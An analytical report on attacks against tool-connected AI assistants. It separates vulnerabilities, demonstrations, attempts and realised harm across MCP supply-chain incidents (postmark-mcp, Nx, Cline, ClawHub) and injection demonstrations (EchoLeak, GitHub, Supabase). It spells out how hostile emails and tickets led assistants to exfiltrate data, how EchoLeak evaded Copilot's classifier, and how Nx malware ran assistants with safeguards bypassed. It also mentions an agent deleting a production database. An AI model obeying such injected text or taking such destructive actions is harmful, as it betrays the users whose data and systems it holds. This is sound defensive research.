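# Real-world incidents involving tool-connected AI assistants, and how they are used to ground threat categories

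## Tool-connected assistants, incidents and threat categories

A tool-connected assistant, or agent, is a program in which a language model chooses which external tools to call and acts on what they return. The tools might search a mailbox, run commands on a computer or query a database. Like a chatbot without tools, the assistant can mislead the person who reads its answer, but it can also send emails or delete files, usually with that person's own permissions. Attackers have exploited this, and security researchers have spent several years demonstrating other possible attacks. People try to build lists of threat categories from the resulting advisories, blog posts and news stories, which are scattered across many sources. A threat category is a named class of attack or failure with a rule for deciding what belongs in it.

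### One request, step by step

In the fictitious example that follows, Dana answers customers' emails for a bicycle parts shop and has an assistant with access to her mailbox and the shop's order database. She asks it to find this week's emails about late orders, look up each order and reply to the customer.

The application first gathers a list of the available tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. Dana's mailbox has one tool for searching and another for sending, and the database has one that runs queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. The application puts these descriptions and Dana's request into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its output. The model then outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. In this case, the call is a mail search covering the past seven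 days.

Ordinary software, not the model, connects to the mailbox. It reads the model's tool call, runs the search and adds the emails to the context. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the application returns results to the model "as part of the conversation flow". The model runs again, takes an order number from the first email and outputs a database query. This continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

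Every request that the mail provider and the database receive is valid and comes from an authorised account. That account may well have far more access than the job needs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The user grants blanket access, and the tools may then read and write in both private and public repositories.

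Many assistants handle these exchanges through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design that divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application Dana sees. It holds the full conversation, manages the link to the language model and enforces permissions. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on Dana's laptop or on a remote machine. Her host would have two clients, one for the mailbox server and one for the database server.

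The protocol's designers wanted to keep servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another. That isolation covers only direct access, so text from an email still reaches a database whenever the model copies it from its context into a query.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), describes this human check as the main defence and often the only one. But the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in a March post on labels for tools that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction.

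Applications can have tools built in without MCP, but MCP has made connecting tools very easy. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries, a figure that reflects developer activity more than the number of users. The version it released that month also dropped the opening handshake and the sessions of earlier versions, which matters when reading an older incident report that involves either.

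### How an email becomes an instruction

The problem starts when the emails enter the model's context. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) represents the prompt p as a single text, an instruction s followed by data x, and the response of the language model f as f(p). The model does not receive s and x through separate channels.

An application can mark where the data begins, and developers can train models to give priority to instructions outside the marks. Both measures help, but the model processes the marks and the marked text in the same way, as a sequence from which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types something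 into a web form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the input as an instruction. He doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

Now a stranger sends the shop an email that looks like a complaint about a late wheel. Further down, it contains instructions for the assistant to fetch the customer list and send it to an outside address. When Dana makes her usual request, the assistant reads this email with the others, queries the database for the customer list and sends it to that address.

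An indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the assistant reads, so that it follows them instead of its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the attack in February 2023, when most discussion still assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In a direct injection the user is the attacker, as Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) put it in *Agentic AI Security*, whereas in an indirect one the attacker supplies or controls third-party material and may never interact with the assistant.

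*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) locates the problem in an authority mismatch, where text from an external source influences what the system does even though the source has no legitimate authority to direct it. Imperative wording alone doesn't make an email an attack. Customers often write to shops in the imperative ("please refund me"), and Dana wants the assistant to take those sentences into account. A customer is entitled to ask for a refund, but not to decide which queries Dana's assistant runs. Anyone classifying incidents therefore needs to know who was allowed to give the assistant which instructions, as well as what the email said.

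Security people call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an attacker gets it to use privileges that the attacker lacks. David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable", and he wants designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can do the worst that the tools permit. The possible damage depends on the combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison has named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol project has adopted his list. Dana's assistant has all three capabilities. Without the tool for sending mail, the stranger's email could still distort a summary, but the stranger would have no obvious way to get the customer list out. The search tool is the same in either case, so examining one tool alone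 can't show the risk of the whole session.

### Installed components, and failures without an attacker

A supply-chain attack reaches users through a component they install, such as a package, an extension or an MCP server. Suppose the bicycle shop adds a free parcel-tracking server from a public registry. The server works for three months, then its publisher issues an update with a few lines of ordinary code that copy the shop's stored passwords to a machine abroad. The language model plays no part in the theft, so even a model immune to injected instructions would not have prevented it.

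Gaire and colleagues list tampered installers and rogue updates among the methods of such attackers. Approval at installation is a weak safeguard against rogue updates because, as the NSA notes, a server that users already trust can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval.

One incident can also combine both kinds of attack. The publisher could have left the code unchanged but added sentences to the parcel-tracking tool's description directing the assistant to forward customers' emails. Because tool descriptions go into the assistant's context, these sentences would work as an injection delivered through the supply chain. A list of categories needs a rule for such cases so that people classify them consistently.

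Some incidents are no-attacker failures. For example, Dana asks the assistant to clear out some test orders, and the model writes a query with too broad a condition, which deletes four hundred real orders. Gaire and colleagues distinguish security from safety, but point out that events easily cross that line, since an injected document can lead a model to conclude wrongly that it has permission to delete a database. It seems best to record whether there was an attacker separately from the damage, because a lost table looks the same to the shop in either case but needs a different remedy.

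### Vulnerability, demonstration, attempt, harm

Reports often run together several things that a classifier has to keep apart.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Dana's assistant reads mail from strangers and can send mail to any address without her approval. That combination was a vulnerability from the day the shop installed the assistant, before any hostile email arrived.

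A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out to show that it works, without targeting any outside victim. For example, a researcher might build a copy of the shop's set-up, fill the database with made-up customers, send the hostile email and receive the customer list at her own address. This shows that the attack can succeed against that configuration, but not that any criminal has tried it.

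An attempted attack has a real attacker and an intended victim, but nothing is lost. For example, a fraudster sends the email to the actual shop, but the assistant only summarises it as an odd complaint, or Dana sees a request to mail the customer list and declines.

A realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered. For example, harm is realised when a fraudster who failed the week before tries again, gets the customer list, and starts sending customers false invoices.

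Conventional software security already distinguishes vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited from those that they could exploit. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, maintains a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Under the criteria in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability qualifies only if someone has exploited it or is doing so, however easy it is to exploit. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, publishes a scale with the values "none", "public PoC" (a public proof of concept) and "active", and it reserves "active" for reliable evidence of use by real attackers. A vulnerability can move up this scale, so CISA advises analysts to time-stamp their answers. The same advice suits incident records, because attackers may later use a technique that had only been demonstrated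 when it was first recorded.

These schemes are not quite detailed enough for cataloguing incidents. According to SecurityWeek, CISA counts an attempt as active exploitation even if it fails because the target was a decoy or was not vulnerable, but it does not count proofs of concept. That is sensible for an agency deciding what others must patch urgently, since even a failed attempt shows that someone is trying. It is less helpful for measuring the harm done by attacks on assistants, because it groups the theft of a business's customer list with a malicious email that the assistant ignored.

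The phrase "real-world" is also too broad to help much. The NSA uses it in the heading of a list of MCP cases, which it describes as risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world". The list includes malicious actors running commands, a demonstration by researchers and a disclosed vulnerability in a testing tool. These are all real in some sense, but they support quite different claims about what attackers do.

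### What threat categories are for

People use threat categories to choose controls, and the shop's three incidents call for different controls. The shop could guard against the hostile email by limiting what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's text. David C relays a simple rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the assistant could still read the complaint about the wheel but could no longer fetch the customer list. The rule would not protect against the parcel-tracking update, so the shop would also want to stay on a version that someone had reviewed. A backup would have helped most with the vanished orders.

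Categories also help with designing tests. Someone testing for indirect injection can move the planted text from an email to a calendar entry or a database record and check each time whether the assistant did something its user had not asked for. Categories help with comparing reports too. A company may call an event a data exposure while a newspaper calls it a hack, and readers need a rule for what belongs in a category to decide whether the two are describing the same kind of event.

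The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have had a similar argument about labels for tools. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, objected to a proposal because he could not see how the new labels would change a client's behavior. The project has since made this a tentative criterion, under which a label that changes no concrete action by the client probably does not belong in the protocol. A similar criterion seems right for threat categories. If two categories always lead to the same control and the same test, there should be some other reason for keeping them separate.

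Chhabra and colleagues say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, because attacks often span several patterns. This overlap is harmless in a survey meant to explain attacks, but in a count of incidents the poisoned tool description from the parcel-tracking server would appear twice, and the totals would exceed the number of events.

Analysts can draw up threat categories without any incidents by examining each connection in a diagram of hosts, clients and servers and listing what could go wrong. This takes little effort, and it may be the only option for a system too new to have a history. But such a list gives a far-fetched attack the same weight as one that happens every week. An incident adds evidence that every step of an attack worked in a deployed system, with permissions somebody had actually granted and whatever defences were running. It may also show what the attacker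 wanted, which can't be learned from a diagram.

There are good reasons not to base threat categories on incidents alone. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but David C says attacks peaked only around 2010, and he fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern. Anyone who had waited for many reported breaches before giving SQL injection a category would have waited too long. Incidents can also go unreported because nobody notices them. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, so some thefts may leave nothing to investigate. A category with no reported incidents can mean that attackers don't use the method, or that victims had no way of knowing they did.

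Incident synthesis combines reports of many events to derive, test or illustrate threat categories. Illustration is the easiest because it needs one example per category, but that example shows only that the category has at least one real case. Testing a list of categories requires records that its makers did not select to fit it. The tester checks whether any records fit none of the categories, or whether two readers sort them differently. Deriving categories from the records is harder still, because the list will leave out any type of threat missing from the records.

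The task is to turn scattered incident reports into defensible threat categories. A reader who doubts a category should be able to find out which events support it, whether they were attacks or demonstrations, who checked the cause, and what rule was used to assign them to that category rather than a similar one.

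## Attacks that reached real users

Between July 2025 and early 2026, attackers used five products to distribute hostile or unauthorised software to the public. Some of the products were AI assistants or add-ons for them, and one was an ordinary programmers' tool whose tampered version used its victims' AI assistants. The language model's role varied widely among the five, and it played no part in the postmark-mcp theft. The five exclude EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated against Microsoft's Copilot, and a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database without being attacked.

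### The email connector that copied its users' mail

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. Its official MCP server, whose code is on GitHub, lets an assistant send messages, use templates and track campaigns. In September 2025 Postmark had not yet published the server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A developer using the name phanpak copied the official code and published it there as postmark-mcp.

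The package's first fifteen versions did what users expected. Koi, a security company whose scanning software flagged the package, found that version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer. The recipient couldn't see the extra copy, and the sender had no reason to look for it. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September.

Suppose Dana's assistant at the bicycle shop had used this server to answer a customer. The model would have output a call to send a message with the right address and text. The server would have added the extra recipient and passed the message on with the shop's credentials. Nothing hostile would have entered the model's context. The tool did not instruct the assistant to copy mail elsewhere, although Koi at one point writes as though an assistant would obey such an instruction. Koi also points out that the assistant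 could not have detected the extra field. If Dana had been approving each message by hand, she would have seen only the model's correct call.

Koi says that such servers have "god-mode permissions" and that users hand over their entire email flow. The added line copied only the messages sent through the tool, but those could still include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

Nobody knows how many people had emails stolen. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20 per cent were in active use, or 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork. Later in the same post, it says that all 1,500 weekly downloads are still compromised, which contradicts its assumption that most were not in use.

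ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports more than 1,643 downloads in total and dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the hostile version. That date is hard to reconcile with Koi's account of a tool that had earned its users' trust over months, and it means that some of the downloads were probably of harmless versions. The download total is also not a count of users, because one team's build system may fetch the same package many times, and security scanners fetch packages too.

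The evidence about the code itself is much better. Postmark confirmed that the package impersonated it and stole users' emails, and said that its own services were unaffected. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of flawed and malicious packages, credits Google's open-source security team with the same finding about version 1.0.16. The entry appeared on 26 September, a day after Infosecurity Magazine's date for Koi's report, so it may not be an independent discovery. Anyone with a copy of the package can still verify the finding by checking one line of code.

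Neither Koi nor Postmark names an organisation that had mail stolen. Somebody very likely did, since a working tool with over a thousand downloads probably had some real users. The developer, whose motive is unknown, did not reply to Koi. He deleted the package from npm, but that left every installed copy running.

### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt that failed to run

Two months earlier, an attacker had sent a prompt to users through an official extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The extension provides Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token (a secret string that a program uses in place of a password) with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's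 public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Anyone who installed that version got the hostile code from the genuine publisher.

The added code ran Amazon Q's command-line tool, which lets developers give the assistant tasks from a terminal, and passed it a prompt. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the prompt as a request for commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. An assistant running in a developer's terminal can usually access whatever the developer can, which for an AWS customer may include live servers.

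AWS inspected the hostile code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from running. It still told customers to remove version 1.84.0 and any copies derived from it. Under this report's definitions, this was an attempted attack, even though the code reached customers' computers.

AWS changed its account of the incident within two days. On 23 July, it wrote that somebody had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change to the code, and that the issue had not affected end users. Its 25 July update said that the malicious code had shipped with the extension. An analyst who filed the incident on the first day could reasonably have recorded an intrusion that Amazon stopped before release. GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217*, the incident's entry in the public numbering system for vulnerabilities, describes the script as "inert", which is accurate but gives little idea of how widely it was distributed.

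It is still unclear how the attacker got in. The attacker claimed to have received administrative rights after submitting a pull request (a proposed code change) from a new account, but a researcher named Bargury found no trace of that request in GitHub's event logs. The news site 404 Media broke the story after the attacker contacted it, and CyberInsider reports that Amazon had not publicly acknowledged the compromised release before then. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". The syntax error may therefore have been deliberate, but it may also have been a careless mistake. The finding that no customer suffered damage comes from AWS itself.

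### Nx: malware that used its victims' assistants

A month later, malware again sent prompts to the AI assistants on developers' machines, and this time the code ran. Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they stayed up for four hours.

*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, traces the intrusion to the title of a pull request. GitHub Actions can run scripts automatically when something happens in a repository. One of the Nx team's scripts checked pull request titles and inserted each one into a shell command without cleaning it first. The attackers submitted a title containing commands, and the script ran them with the repository's permissions. Those permissions were broad because the repository still had an old default setting, which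 GitHub had made stricter in February 2023 only for new repositories.

From there the attackers obtained a token that could write to the repository, put a malicious script on a new branch and started the publishing process on that branch. The process gave their script the token for publishing to npm. No language model was involved. The flaw is a type of injection, like SQL injection, and careful handling of the title would have prevented it.

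The attack used AI assistants only after a victim had installed a compromised Nx package. An installation script searched the machine for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Snyk reports that the script also tried to run Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q with options that bypass their safeguards, and prompt them to search the files for sensitive material. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* calls this a novel technique in supply-chain malware.

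This attack differs from indirect prompt injection in a way that matters for classification. The malware started the assistant itself and sent the request from the user's own account, as the user would have done. Marking untrusted content in the prompt would not have helped, because the attacker supplied the whole prompt.

It is hard to say how much the assistants added to the theft. Strumpflohner writes only that the malware "attempted" to use them. In *s1ngularity*, a secondary account, kfchou says that some tools refused the harmful prompts while many carried them out. But Wiz's *s1ngularity* describes the script itself as systematically looking for sensitive files and extracting credentials, so it could have found many of the secrets on a machine with no assistant installed. The script also tampered with the files that run when a terminal opens, apparently to lock victims out by shutting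 down their machines.

The consequences are clearer than in any of the other four cases. In August, The Hacker News (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, had counted 1,346 repositories with the malware's telltale name and 2,349 distinct secrets, most of them keys and tokens for GitHub. The number of victims may be lower than the number of repositories, because the malware numbered the repositories in series and one account could have held several.

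Between 28 and 29 August, an attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz reports that this affected over 5,500 repositories belonging to more than 400 users and organisations. These figures show that the attack harmed users, and nobody has a similar count of affected parties for postmark-mcp. But they cover only this second phase, so they are a poor guide to how many people installed the package.

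Some of those people may not have asked for an update. Socket reports that the Nx team's extension for Visual Studio Code automatically installed the latest version of Nx when it started, which spread the malicious versions until a fix on 27 August.

### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

In the Cline case, a hostile prompt seems to have made a tampered package possible. Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers have announced five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up another assistant, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the project's GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that any GitHub user could trigger this assistant by opening an issue, and that it could run shell commands. The issue's title went directly into the assistant's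 prompt.

The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes his tests on a copy of the repository, where the model ran his planted commands in every attempt. The sorting job's permissions seemed to give an attacker little power, because the job could read the code and write on issues but could not change the code or publish anything.

The weak point was a cache, where automatic jobs keep files so they don't have to download them again. GitHub let the sorting job share a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could force the genuine files out of the cache and leave altered ones for the publishing job to load. The publishing job held the tokens for publishing Cline, which worked for ordinary releases as well as nightly ones. Someone who examined only the assistant's tools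 and permissions would have missed this weakness.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

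On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

*Supply Chain Attack Secretly Installs OpenClaw for Cline Users* (2026) reports more than 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* collects five reports of the event, one of which puts the tool's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The 4,000 figure therefore looks like ordinary traffic for a working day, including any downloads by automated systems. It does not mean that 4,000 people found an agent on their computers that they had not chosen to install.

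Rizwan rates the impact as low and says that nobody accessed or removed user data. He also says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. That seems too generous, since people should get to choose whether to install an agent with wide access to their computer, but there is no evidence that anyone used these copies to steal anything.

It is less certain than most summaries suggest that prompt injection was how the attacker got in. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, while the AI Incident Database writes "reportedly exploited". OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, attributes the release to a compromised token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that there is no public confirmation of exactly how the attacker stole it. Rizwan describes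 what an attacker could have done with the sorting assistant but cites no log or issue showing that someone did it.

The most direct evidence comes from Khan, who found odd failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published. He considers the sorting assistant the most obvious way in, but says the first step remains unclear. A careful record would therefore list the token misuse and the unauthorised release as confirmed, the poisoned cache as likely, and the prompt injection as an inference. The inference is a good one because Khan had shown that the route worked and no other has come to light.

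### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers had already targeted OpenClaw. Its users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package that consists largely of written instructions for the agent and sometimes includes code. Installing one therefore gives new instructions to an agent that generally has broad access to the computer it runs on.

In early February 2026, the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw bot he uses for work audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. Koi (2026), his employer, reported that 341 were malicious and 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. On 16 February, Koi raised the malicious total to 824. The marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12 per cent to under 8 per cent.

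Most of the ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities or similar conveniences. Their documentation looked professional but listed a "prerequisite" for using the skill. On Windows, this was a program that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, it was a command that fetched Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

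Accounts differ on who was meant to follow these instructions. Koi describes a person who reads the page and pastes the command into a terminal. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same kind of text as telling the agent to decode and run the command. In the first account, the attacker tricks the user, and the assistant is only the bait. The second is an injection delivered through an installed component, like the poisoned tool description in the parcel-tracking example. The same skill could have worked both ways on different machines, and neither company has figures on how often each happened.

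A few skills worked without anyone following instructions. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market and a hidden line that gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. A supposed weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address. As with postmark-mcp, the agent made a reasonable call and the code behind it did something else.

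ClawHub responded to the early reports by adding automated screening, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. One hid its payload in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, making the file too large for many scanners to process. Two delivered malware that steals data from Macs, and one of them had passed the automated audit. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and OpenClaw banned the accounts.

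There is little doubt that the malicious skills existed. Koi published their names, Unit 42 cites Trend Micro's separate confirmation that skills were distributing the Mac malware, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* offers a further analysis. The agreement between Koi and Unit 42 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Unit 42 lists a Koi product among those Palo Alto Networks offers its customers. But all of these firms counted skills, not how many people installed one or how many of those people lost a password or a wallet, so 824 malicious skills might have produced thousands of victims or very few.

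### Have criminals used indirect prompt injection successfully?

The other two skills in Unit 42's set involved no conventional malware. One of them, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher earned commission through advice that looked impartial to the user, and could change the recommendations at any time without modifying the installed skill.

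The skill letssendit instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price, before allocating any to the agents, and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 refers to multiple confirmed launches but does not say how much anyone lost.

Both schemes use text to steer an agent for the benefit of someone other than its user, so they are closely related to indirect prompt injection. They differ from the hostile email to Dana's shop because the user installed the text on purpose, thinking it was something else.

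There is much less evidence that criminals have succeeded with hostile text in an email or a web page. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a collection of cases from the French security company Intrinsec, contains 20 real incidents and 16 pieces of research. It lists two real incidents and three research cases under indirect prompt injection, compared with four real incidents and two research cases under supply-chain and platform compromise.

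One of the two real injection incidents is closer to aggressive marketing than to crime. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind links labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a link opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt that tried to make it remember the company as a trusted source. The atlas describes lasting bias in the assistant's recommendations as a possibility, and reports no case of a customer buying the wrong product as a result.

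*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection attacks on AI agents. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish that the tools work against a deployed assistant or that anyone has lost anything to them.

The Cline release is the best-documented case from 2026 in which an outsider probably used injected text to attack real users. The release succeeded, and the injection probably did too. It is doubtful that the attacker was a criminal in the usual sense, because whoever held the token could have sent password-stealing code to everyone who updated, but used the token to install a free program instead.

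The table sets out the five attacks, with inferences marked as such.

| Attack | Entry point | Authority | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | An npm package that imitated Postmark's official MCP server | Sending email through the user's Postmark account | The tool's code added a hidden recipient to every message | Theft of outgoing mail very likely; number of victims unknown |
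| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A GitHub token with inappropriate permissions, then an official release | The developer's command line and cloud account | The added code was meant to prompt the assistant to wipe both | None, according to AWS, because a syntax error stopped the code |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A pull request title that ran as shell commands, then a stolen npm token | The developer's files, GitHub account and installed assistants | Malware searched for secrets, partly by prompting the assistants, and published them | 2,349 secrets leaked; over 5,500 private repositories exposed, affecting more than 400 users and organisations |
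| Cline release, February 2026 | An issue title read by a sorting assistant (inferred), then an npm token left active by mistake | Shell access for the assistant; a cache shared with the job that held the publishing tokens | An unknown person published an altered version | OpenClaw installed without consent on an unknown number of machines; no known data theft |
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Skills in a public marketplace | Broad access to the user's computer and the agent's accounts | Fake prerequisites installed malware; some skills hid hostile code or steered the agent for profit | 824 malicious skills by mid-February; number of victims unknown |

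## Demonstrations reported as breaches

Researchers have repeatedly shown that hostile text can make an assistant give away private data. Three of the best-known attacks, on Microsoft's Copilot and on the MCP servers for GitHub and Supabase, have no known victim. Other writers have still described them as a real-world exploit, a breach and a data leak. Someone building threat categories from those descriptions could easily conclude that criminals regularly steal data this way.

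### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but an email they send to an employee can end up in that context.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. The attack began with an email telling Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. Microsoft used a classifier to catch such emails, but the researchers worded theirs as if for a human reader and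 never mentioned an assistant. They also made it long and divided it into sections on everyday office subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve part of it for many different questions.

Getting the data out took more work, because Copilot could not send emails on its own. The researchers got it to include an image in its answer instead. The image's address contained the stolen information, so when the browser automatically requested the image, it sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The page that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from anywhere on request.

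The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link. It still worked only if the employee asked Copilot something and Copilot retrieved the email. Anything in Copilot's context could then leak, including earlier messages in the chat.

*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), dates the fix to May 2025 and the public announcement to 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia writes that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none.

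EchoLeak was a demonstration against a product that thousands of businesses were using, and there is no evidence that anyone else carried out the attack before the fix. Outsiders have to take Microsoft's word that no customers were affected. Few victims would have noticed anything to report, because they would have seen at most something like a broken image, and the attacker's email told Copilot never to mention it. But Microsoft was in a good position to look for thefts, since the finished attack sent the data through one of Microsoft's own services.

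### The GitHub and Supabase servers

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could use GitHub's official MCP server to reach private code. Maheshwar (2025) summarises the attack in *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches*. The attacker posts an issue containing hostile instructions in a public repository. An assistant that reads the issue then copies material from the developer's private repositories into a pull request on a public one, where the attacker can read it. In the demonstration, this material included details of internal projects and salaries.

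The attack depended on a single access token that covered both public and private repositories, the kind of blanket access the NSA warns about. With a token for only the public repository, the assistant could not have copied private data. Maheshwar does not mention a fix to the server or name any developer who lost data to an attacker.

The Supabase case followed in July. Supabase hosts databases, and its MCP server lets an assistant query them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, relays a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, filed by an attacker, contains instructions to read a table of secret tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant can read the table because its database account bypasses the rules about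 who may see which rows. It follows the instructions, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket.

Here one server supplied all three capabilities that make data theft possible. The private data and the hostile text were in the same database, and the assistant could send data out by writing to that database. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting that would have blocked those writes, but it protected only the customers who used it. Willison wanted the documentation to be much more explicit about the danger.

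Willison introduces the case with the words "They imagine a scenario" and does not make clear whether General Analysis ran the attack from start to finish or only reasoned it through. He reports no theft from a real customer.

The three attacks differ in how much they reveal about other users' risk. EchoLeak worked against Copilot as Microsoft supplied it, and Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented it, so almost any customer was vulnerable. The other two worked only if the user had granted the assistant broad access. Many developers had probably done so, but neither Maheshwar nor Willison gives a figure.

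### How a possible leak becomes a leak

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack on a language model application that "can be weaponized by adversaries". Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration". Their title includes "real-world", and they write that there had been no confirmed real-world breaches before EchoLeak, which implies that it was one. But they also report no evidence of exploitation in the wild and conclude that its private disclosure prevented harm.

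The paper's title is defensible if "real-world" refers to Copilot, which is a real product. But someone who finds the paper in a list of references can't tell whether "real-world" describes the product or an attack. Ravia, one of the researchers who found the vulnerability, added to the confusion by writing that it "results in concrete cybersecurity damage", although he reports no damage to anyone.

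The description of the Supabase case changed even more. In July 2025, Willison wrote in a headline that the server "can" leak a database. In December, Gaire and colleagues said in their list of contributions that they would reconstruct "real-world incidents, such as the Supabase data leak". They did not say there that Willison had presented the developer, the ticket and the attacker as part of an imagined scenario.

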